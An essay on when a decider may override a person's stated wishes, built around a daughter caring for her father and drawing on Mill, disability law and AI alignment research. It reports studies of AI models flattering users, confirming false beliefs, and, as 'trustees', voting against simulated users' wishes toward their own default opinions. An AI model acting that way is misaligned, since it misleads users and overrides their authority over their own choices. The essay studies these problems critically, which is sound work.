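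Ratings were well below average when there were signs that people had acted against their own values. Often the sign was that they said they regretted a message the assistant had written. But ratings were above average when there were signs that people had adopted a false belief. This makes sense, because people can regret a message once they see its effect, but someone who has come to believe in a plot against them doesn't think they have been misled. Developers can therefore use low ratings to find harm that users have noticed, but may miss harm that users haven't noticed if they rely on ratings alone.

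The study doesn't show that training on approval taught Claude to behave like this. Sharma and colleagues tested the possibility with 360 invented prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies. For each prompt, they generated 32 replies and selected the best according to a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Stronger selection did not much change how often replies were disempowering, so the standard reward model did not correct the problem. One trained directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might have made such replies more common. Among the conversations that users rated, concerning ones became more frequent during 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether new models had caused the rise or whether different people had begun leaving ratings and confiding in the assistant.

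Meta's experiment with hearts is still the clearest evidence that training itself widens the gap between what users approve of and what benefits them, though it measured benefit by annotators' opinions of the replies. Shapira and colleagues also report that a model endorsed users' mistakes more often after training with human feedback than before it. The other studies show that people approve of replies that don't seem to serve them well. Training on that approval would probably produce more such replies, but nobody has measured how much of the flattery in today's assistants comes from such training.

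Sharma and colleagues offer another explanation for the high ratings: people have a robust desire to defer, and it may often be reasonable. Suppose Ana's father, Tomas, is in hospital, and she has to tell his brother, whom she has never got on with. She asks the assistant to write the message and sends it unchanged. A strict rater could count this as potential disempowerment, because she has handed over something personal. But she was exhausted, the message was accurate and tactful, and she spent the evening with her father instead of rewriting it. If she gave the assistant a thumbs up, she would be truthfully reporting that it had helped. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring is not harmful in itself, since patients defer to doctors and children to parents.

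This reading fits people who asked for help with a message more closely than people who wanted a conspiracy confirmed. Someone who asks whether his neighbours are spying on him is asking for the truth, and getting a false answer doesn't mean he has handed over a decision. Even with messages, an immediate rating can't distinguish Ana from a man who lets the assistant conduct his whole courtship and later says that the words weren't his. Asking both of them again a month later would help, but it wouldn't help much with the man who believes his neighbours are spying on him, because he may still be just as grateful.

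## When to override a stated wish

A daughter who does whatever her father asks can serve him as badly as an assistant that tells people whatever they approve of. The obvious remedy is for the decider to use her own judgment. Political theorists have long debated the same choice for elected representatives, who can act as delegates and carry out the wishes people express, or act as trustees and use their own judgment of people's interests. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) quotes the best-known defence of trustees, Edmund Burke's 1774 speech to the electors of Bristol. Burke told them that a representative owes them his judgment and "betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion".

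The electors could decide for themselves whether Burke's judgment was any good, and by 1780 he had lost so much support in Bristol that he withdrew from the poll. But if Ana moves Tomas into a care home against his wishes and turns out to be wrong, he can't vote her out, and she will decide whether his complaints count.

### Ana's opinion is a proxy too

Arguments for overriding a wish usually start from a case where the decider is plainly right, such as hiding Tomas's shoes on a January night. But Ana will sometimes feel just as sure when she is wrong, because she judges what is good for her father by what she happens to notice. She knows about both times he left the gas on, but not that he spends most afternoons at the back fence teaching the neighbours' boy to play cribbage. She is at work then, and neither he nor the boy has thought to mention it.

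Physical harm is also easier to see than boredom. If Tomas dies in a fire at home, people will ask why Ana left him there, but nobody will question her if he spends four years bored in a care home. So even a conscientious decision-maker will tend to give safety more weight than the person they are deciding for would.

Ana also has interests of her own. If her father moved, she would get her weekends back, but the fees would use up the money he means to leave her. She has no reason to think these opposing interests cancel out.

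Ana's mistakes are also harder to discover than Tomas's. He finds out every day what living at home is like. If she moves him and he is miserable, she can tell herself that he is still settling in or that his illness is getting worse, and she will never see the life he would have had at home. Her confidence is weak evidence that she is right, since the relatives whom Hammami and colleagues questioned were very confident about deciding for each other but predicted each other's views badly.

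Burke's argument assumes a wise representative. James Madison, who also thought elected representatives should refine the public's opinions, admitted in the *Federalist Papers* that "enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm".

### Knowing best and having the right to decide

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gave two kinds of reason for leaving people alone, which are easy to confuse. One is that ordinary people know far more about their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else can, and care more about how their lives go. He concluded that when the public interferes in someone's private conduct, it will probably do so wrongly and in the wrong place.

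Overriding a stated wish also raises a question of authority. Mill held that society may use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant".

The claim that people know their own interests best is truer of some subjects than others. Tomas knows better than anyone whether he is lonely, but he knows less than the pharmacist about his heart tablets. If superior knowledge were the only reason to leave people alone, a decider who knew better could always overrule them. A doctor could then forbid a patient to smoke, provided the doctor was right about the risks and about how much the patient enjoyed smoking.

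Evidence that someone is mistaken doesn't by itself give anyone else the authority to decide for them. Suppose a man of fifty wants to spend his savings on a wooden boat. His sister, who builds boats for a living, correctly tells him that it is rotten and that he will regret buying it. Being right about the boat doesn't entitle her to make the decision for him.

Mill defended this authority by its long-run effects on human well-being, and said he gave up any advantage his argument could draw from a basic right independent of those effects. People who choose for themselves develop their judgment and character, and a society that tries to use force only where it would help will often pick the wrong cases. Other defenders of a right to decide think it holds even if respecting it makes people's lives worse.

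Mill and someone who thinks the right to choose for oneself is basic would disagree about a decider who really could tell when to override a person's wishes. Such a decider would weaken Mill's argument against interference, though people would still lose the practice of choosing for themselves. For someone who thinks the right is basic, the decider's accuracy makes no difference. The disagreement matters more as AI systems come to know more than their users about medicine, money and the law.

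Mill also limited his principle to people in possession of their faculties, excluding children and anyone who still needs others' care. In one of his examples, a man is about to cross a bridge that is certainly unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. A passer-by may seize him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the passer-by should warn the man and let him judge whether crossing is worth the risk, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly. Mill could therefore have accepted Ana hiding her father's shoes at eleven at night, but not her using one bad evening as grounds for running the rest of his life.

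### How much weight each opinion deserves

If Ana only wants to know what would be best for her father, Tomas, she can treat his opinion and hers as measurements of the same thing. Let x be how much better staying at home would be for him than moving to the care home near her, with x negative if moving would be better. As with the hundred care arrangements, the error in Tomas's report has a standard deviation of 1, and the error in Ana's judgment has one of 2. Suppose neither is biased, the errors are independent, and there is no other information.

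The best estimate weights each opinion by 1 divided by the variance of its error. The variances are 1 and 4, so the weights are in the ratio 1 to 1/4, and the estimate is

(4/5 × his report) + (1/5 × her judgment).

If Ana's father reports +2 and she judges −3, the estimate is 1.6 − 0.6 = 1, in favour of staying. The estimate would favour the care home only if Ana judged it better by more than 8. They disagree by 5, and the best guess is that he is off by 1 and she is off by 4. If Ana overrides her father whenever they disagree, she gives her own opinion a weight of 1 when it should be 1/5.

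Her opinion still improves the estimate slightly, reducing the error variance from 1 for his report alone to 0.8 for the two combined. But both this gain and the weights depend on the assumptions.

| Errors | Weight on his report | Weight on her judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Independent and unbiased | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| His report may also have a bias, of unknown direction, with a standard deviation of 2 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
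| Her judgment may also have a bias, of unknown direction, with a standard deviation of 3 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Late evening, when the standard deviation of his error is 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Her judgment is his report plus errors of her own | 1.00 | 0.00 |

An uncertain bias works like extra variance. In the second row, it raises the variance of Ana's father's report from 1 to 1 + 4 = 5. The variance of Ana's judgment is 4, so hers now deserves slightly more weight than his. The fourth row shows why Ana can trust her father's view of the care home at ten in the morning but not at ten at night.

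If Ana knows the size and direction of a bias, she should subtract it before combining the opinions. Suppose Tomas has grown used to a lonely house and overstates its advantages by 2. His corrected report is 0, the estimate becomes −0.6, and moving looks slightly better. But suppose Ana badly needs a rest and overstates the advantages of moving by 3. Her corrected judgment is also 0, so the estimate is 0 and neither option looks better. If she had corrected only her father's bias, she would have concluded that moving was better, as she wanted.

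She is more likely to overlook her own bias than his. If she does, and his report is unbiased, her error of 3 shifts the combined estimate by 0.6 on average. The expected squared error rises to 0.8 + 0.36 = 1.16. She would have done better to rely on his report alone.

The last row of the table concerns shared error. Suppose Ana has never seen the care home and knows only what Tomas told her about it. Her opinion then contains all his mistakes, plus some of her own with a variance of 3. If c is the covariance of the two errors, meaning how far they vary together, the best weight on his report is

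(4 − c) / (5 − 2c).

If their errors were independent, c would be 0 and the weight on his view would be 4/5. Here c is 1, so that weight is 3/3 = 1 and her opinion deserves none. When the two agree, she may feel that she has confirmed his view, but her agreement adds no independent evidence. She could make her opinion more useful by going to see the home without him.

All these weights depend on estimates of how accurate each person is, and Ana makes those estimates herself. If she reverses them, believing that her error has a standard deviation of 1 and his has 2, she will give his report a weight of only 1/5. The true error variance of her estimate is then 0.04 × 1 + 0.64 × 4 = 2.6, more than twice the variance of 1 she would get by accepting his report.

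### What the formula leaves out

This calculation doesn't include any right Tomas may have to decide for himself. The formula estimates which option is better for him, but a right to decide concerns who chooses. If Ana's judgment were perfect, her error variance would be 0 and the formula would give her father's report no weight, yet someone who believes Tomas has a right to decide would think he still had it.

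One could try to account for the right by adding a bonus, say 3, to whichever option Tomas chooses. This makes sense if running one's own life is part of well-being, as some objective list theorists believe. He then stays at home unless the estimate favours moving by more than 3. But the bonus treats his choice as one more thing that is good for him, like company or decent food, and a right differs from such goods in at least two ways.

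The authority to decide belongs to a particular person, however good other people's judgment may be. Suppose a geriatrician who has never met the family could predict Tomas's well-being twice as accurately as Tomas can. The geriatrician's opinion would deserve more weight than Tomas's, but that accuracy would not give the geriatrician the authority to move him.

Tomas can also give Ana his right to decide. If he says, "You choose, I'm sick of thinking about it," she may make a choice for him that would have been wrong a minute earlier, even though nobody's judgment has become more accurate and neither option has become better for him.

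The right is still not absolute. Many people who believe in it would pull a competent man off a railway line before arguing with him. They think the right gives way when the harm is bad enough, but they can't use the formula to find that point. They also generally think the right depends on being able to make the decision, not on making it well. Similarly, under the Mental Capacity Act, an unwise decision is not enough to show that someone lacks capacity. Ana therefore has to ask whether her father understands the choice before she asks whether he is right.

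### What happened when AI models acted as trustees

Fulay and colleagues tested how an AI model's votes on someone's behalf change when it acts as a trustee instead of a delegate. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 fictional Americans of varied backgrounds. Four models then voted for these people on two sets of proposals. One set covered carbon emissions, genetically modified food, free trade, fluoride in water and vaccination, where experts broadly agree. The other covered contested matters such as immigration, abortion and the minimum wage.

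As a delegate, a model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how good a "yes" and a "no" would be for that person, and voted for the option with the higher total. In one version, the model scored each option from 0 to 100 for each of the next six five-year periods. The total for an option was

u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅,

where u₀ is the score for the first five years and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. Suppose "yes" scores 40 in the first period and 70 in each later one, and "no" scores 60 throughout. With α = 0.2, "no" wins by about 75 to 57. With α = 1, "yes" wins by 390 to 360. Another version used just two scores, for the short term and the long term.

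The researchers also asked each model for its own opinion of every proposal, with no voter in mind. On contested issues, the models leaned liberal. When they acted as trustees with the long term weighted heavily, their votes moved towards these default opinions. Agreement with the default rose from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet, 63% to 83% for GPT-4o, 65% to 78% for Claude Haiku, and 62% to 73% for GPT-4o-mini. Averaged across the models, the share of votes for more immigration rose from 59% when they acted as delegates to 92% when they acted as trustees.

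Most of the movement came from certain groups of voters. The table gives the share of votes on contested issues that matched the model's default.

| Simulated voters | Delegate | Trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

A trustee of this kind would barely change how it voted on behalf of a well-off independent, but it would often vote against what it expected a Republican to want, on the grounds that it knew what was good for them.

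Trustees did better on the issues where experts agree. Support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%, and Republicans' agreement with the experts rose from 68% to 87%. Fulay and colleagues conclude that trustees can promote people's welfare on well-understood issues but risk paternalism and bias on contested ones.

The evidence for the benefit is weaker than the evidence for the bias. On all five expert-backed issues, the models' default opinions already matched the experts', so the experiment can't show whether the trustees reached the experts' position by thinking about voters' long-term interests or by moving towards their own opinions, as they did on immigration. GPT-4o-mini moved slightly away from the experts on average, mainly because its answers on tariffs and modified food changed with the wording of the proposal.

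Expert agreement is also a proxy for the voter's good. A limit on carbon emissions may be an excellent policy, yet a particular coal miner may lose his job because of it. Because the voters were invented, nobody could check the predictions or ask anyone whether they would welcome a trustee. Under delegates, Republicans agreed with the default only 19% of the time. This may partly reflect a model's caricature of Republicans, in which case the experiment exaggerates how far trustees depart from what real Republicans want.

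Even so, the experiment illustrates the danger in Ana's position. Someone who asks what is really good for another person will tend to conclude that it is what she already believed in. Ana's mistakes are at least limited to her own case. A million daughters who misjudge their fathers will err in different directions, some towards freedom and others towards safety, but a single model acting as trustee for a million people would lean the same way every time. Fulay and colleagues warn that this would concentrate power in the companies that build the models, and they want developers to tell users explicitly when a system is acting on its own view of their interests.

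### Helping the person to decide

Besides obeying Tomas or overriding him, Ana can help him make the decision himself. Article 12 of the 2006 UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with everyone else. Legal capacity is the standing to make decisions that the law recognises, such as signing a lease or refusing an operation. The article also requires governments to give disabled people access to the support they may need to exercise it.

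In 2014 the UN committee that monitors the convention interpreted it to mean that poor decision-making ability never justifies taking away someone's legal capacity. The committee said governments must replace systems in which one person decides for another on the basis of best interests with supported decision-making, in which the person decides with help. If serious efforts fail to establish what the person wants, others should act on the "best interpretation" of the person's will and preferences.

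To support Tomas, Ana or a friend would explain his choices on a good morning, one at a time and in short sentences, with photographs of the rooms. They would take him to see the home, give him a few days, ask again, and then help him tell the council his decision. This improves on asking whether he "has capacity", because a man who can't choose between three care packages from a ten-page leaflet at six in the evening may choose well over breakfast.

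The committee's interpretation has many critics. In 2015 Melvyn Freeman and other mental health specialists argued in *The Lancet Psychiatry* that a complete ban on deciding for others would endanger rights it was meant to protect, including the rights to life and health. Someone in a psychotic crisis may refuse the treatment that would restore their ability to decide. When Canada and Australia ratified the convention, they declared that they understood it to allow substitute decisions in some circumstances.

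The "best interpretation" standard also looks much like substituted judgment. If Tomas is unconscious after a stroke, someone still has to work out whether he would want a ventilator. Relatives make such predictions correctly 68% of the time, and renaming the task won't improve their accuracy.

George Szmukler, a psychiatrist sympathetic to the convention, points to another gap. A person's will, meaning their settled beliefs, values and commitments, can conflict with their preference of the moment. Szmukler thinks the will should generally come first. That rule gives the right answer when Tomas heads for the door at eleven at night, because nothing in his settled plans calls for risking frostbite. It is less helpful when settled values and present happiness conflict over years, as they did for Margo.

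Supporters can also control people without appearing to. If Ana "helps" her father to agree with her, the decision appears to be his, whereas if she overrides him openly, he knows who did it and an official or a court can review the decision. In 2013 the law professors Nina Kohn, Jeremy Blumenthal and Amy Campbell found that researchers knew little about how supported decision-making worked in practice, and warned that it could let unaccountable supporters steer the people they were meant to help. Defenders can answer that Article 12 requires safeguards against conflicts of interest and undue influence, and that guardians have abused their powers too. Both points are fair, but neither shows that support leaves people freer in practice.

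I agree with the committee that support should come first, but not that it can always replace a substitute decision. Tomas's supporters should ideally include someone who gains nothing from the outcome, such as one of the men he plays cards with.

### The norms of a good assistant

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects the assumption that an AI system serves someone well by satisfying their preferences as fully as possible. A common way to infer those preferences is to assume that people choose better options more often than worse ones, with random errors. The probability of a choice is then proportional to e^(βU), where U is its expected value to the person. When β is 0, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, they almost always choose the best option. But real errors are systematic, because framing and fear of loss push people in particular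 directions. Ana's weighting formula has the same defect if she assumes that her father's reports are unbiased.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that better models of error would not be enough, because people construct their preferences from their reasons and values, and those preferences change over time and between situations. A system may be able to maximise a score on a narrow task where people are willing to trade off their values, but a general assistant can't, because it has no stable and complete set of preferences to serve. They propose that it should instead follow the norms of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in those norms should negotiate and agree on them.

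Human roles already have norms of this sort. A good solicitor tells a client if his will is unfair to one of his sons, but she still writes it as he wishes, provided he understands what he is signing, even if she thinks a different will would make his family happier. A home carer follows different norms, and can refuse to pour a large whisky for someone who has taken sleeping pills. What each may do depends on their role as well as on who has better judgment, so the proposal, unlike the formula, leaves room for a right to decide.

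Appealing to norms leaves the original question open. Most people would agree that a good assistant respects the client's wishes and cares about the client's interests, but they disagree about what it should do when those conflict. Solicitors and carers developed their norms over generations, often after scandals, and professional bodies can punish people who break them. The norms for AI assistants are only a few years old, and so far the companies that sell the assistants have written most of them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their paper as a critical review and a research agenda, and do not claim to have settled what the norms should be.

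### Rules for Claude and GPT

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for training its assistant, Claude. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith tell Claude to attend to a user's deeper goals and unstated standards as well as what the user asks for. They also ask it to respect the user's autonomy and consider the user's long-term well-being. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude thinks is wrong, Claude should voice its concern and then try to fix the bug the user's way.

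The same approach applies when users may harm themselves. If someone plans something legal but very dangerous, Claude can express concern but should respect that the decision is theirs. It shouldn't assume too much about what a user "really" wants. Askell and Carlsmith write that excessive caution has real downsides, and they list lecturing and condescension among the faults to avoid.

Well-being matters most in the rules on flattery and dependence. Claude should not encourage people to rely on it unless they would endorse that reliance on reflection. Someone who asks for code may have no wish to learn to write it, but that is less likely if they have said they want to become a better programmer. When a user depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

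The phrase "on reflection" raises the same problems as informed preferences, since Claude has to guess what the user would endorse. But a mistaken guess does limited damage if the user can see it and object. The constitution's honesty rules help here, because Claude should never try to create a false impression, even with a white lie. It could not persuade Tomas to move by telling him it was only for a fortnight, as a relative who thinks she knows best might.

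On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. OpenAI treats faithfulness to human intent as the foundation of the five. Another value is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

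Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the spec's most direct passage on stated wishes. OpenAI rejects a model that follows instructions only literally or seeks immediate approval. It also rejects one that privately decides what someone "really" wants. GPT should consider how users might respond to relevant information or a chance to think. For example, it could point out that they may regret sending an angry email. But it must not treat its prediction of what they would eventually choose as "a decision the user has already made".

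Informed preferences have a sensible use under that rule. Ana can use her guess about what her father would want if he knew more to choose what to tell him and what to ask, but she can't treat the guess as his answer.

The two companies therefore take much the same position. The assistant should look beyond the literal request, speak up if it expects the user to regret it, and then generally leave the decision to the user. Neither document settles what to do when the user can't reflect. Suppose Tomas, confused at eleven at night, tells an assistant to cancel his morning carer for good. A warning may mean nothing to him. The assistant could ask whether the message can wait until after breakfast, but if he insists, respecting his choice conflicts with protecting his welfare. Askell and Carlsmith tell Claude to take more care where users may be vulnerable, though it may have no way of knowing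 that Tomas is. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's document have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

Publishing a rule also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" its new rulebook (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). Anthropic admits something similar about Claude. Training on users' approval can push an assistant towards flattery whatever its rulebook contains.

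### Deciding for Tomas

Ana can handle her father's wishes case by case. If he wants to wear a wool suit in July, she can mention the heat and then let him decide. The worst outcome is an uncomfortable afternoon, and he can take off the jacket.

The walk on a January night differs in nearly every respect. He could die, he believes something false about where he is going, and by morning he will probably be able to discuss it. Ana should stop him as gently as she can, and at breakfast she should ask what he would like her to do next time. If he agrees to an alarm on the front door and to her walking him round the block and home, she will be following his wish when she turns him back.

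Leaving the gas on could also cause an explosion that kills the neighbours. Preventing that isn't paternalism, and even Mill would allow it. Ana can have the gas cut off and an electric cooker put in without deciding whether her father may risk his own life. But she should be honest with herself about which danger worries her, since "the neighbours" could become an excuse for any restriction she wants to impose.

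The right response also depends on why the wish is unreliable. If Tomas refuses a carer because he thinks carers steal, Ana can introduce him to one and keep his wallet at her flat. If his real reason is embarrassment about being washed by a stranger, a carer who only cooks and tidies may suit him. Neither reason justifies forcing a carer on him. If he no longer misses his card games because she spent the winter warning him about germs, she should invite his friends back before she asks him again. If he refuses to spend money on care because he wants to leave it to her, he may not be mistaken. She can tell him truthfully that she would rather he spent it, but the decision is his.

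High stakes are often treated as a reason to override a stated wish. Buchanan and Brock held that the riskier a choice is for the patient, the more competent the patient must be for others to respect it. On their view, Tomas could be competent to accept a heart operation that will probably save him, but not competent to refuse it. That seems odd, since he has to understand the same facts either way. It also allows a decider to call him competent whenever he agrees with her. It is better to check more carefully when more is at stake, by asking on several days and bringing in someone with nothing to gain or lose from the answer. Overriding a wish can also do serious harm, as it would if Ana wrongly moved her father out of the house he has lived in for forty years.

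For the care home itself, reversibility matters most. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 40% chance that the home would make her father's life better by 6 and a 60% chance that it would make it worse by 6. Moving him permanently has an expected value of 0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 6 = −1.2, which is worse than the 0 from leaving him where he is. Suppose instead that he tries the home for a month and goes back if it doesn't suit him, and that the upset of the trial lowers its value by 0.5. If a month is long enough to tell reliably whether the home suits him, the expected value is 0.4 × 6 − 0.5 = 1.9.

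Nearly all of that gain depends on his being able to go back. If half of the people who should return never do, because the family has rented out the house or because they have become too confused to insist, the expected value falls to 0.4 × 6 − 0.3 × 6 − 0.5 = 0.1. So Ana should keep the house heated and the garden watered, and write down before the trial what would count as failure. She should also ask one of his friends to visit without her in the third week and find out what he says.

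Tomas may still refuse to try it. If he refuses on several good mornings, after seeing the place and talking to his old friend there, and can say what might happen to him at home, Ana has no mistake left to correct. She can keep making the house safer in ways he accepts, and ask again the next time he falls. She will probably still think he would be happier in the room near the vegetable garden, and she may be right, but the decision is his. If he can no longer follow the question on any morning, even with help, she will have to decide for him, and what he told her on the good mornings will be some of the best evidence she has.
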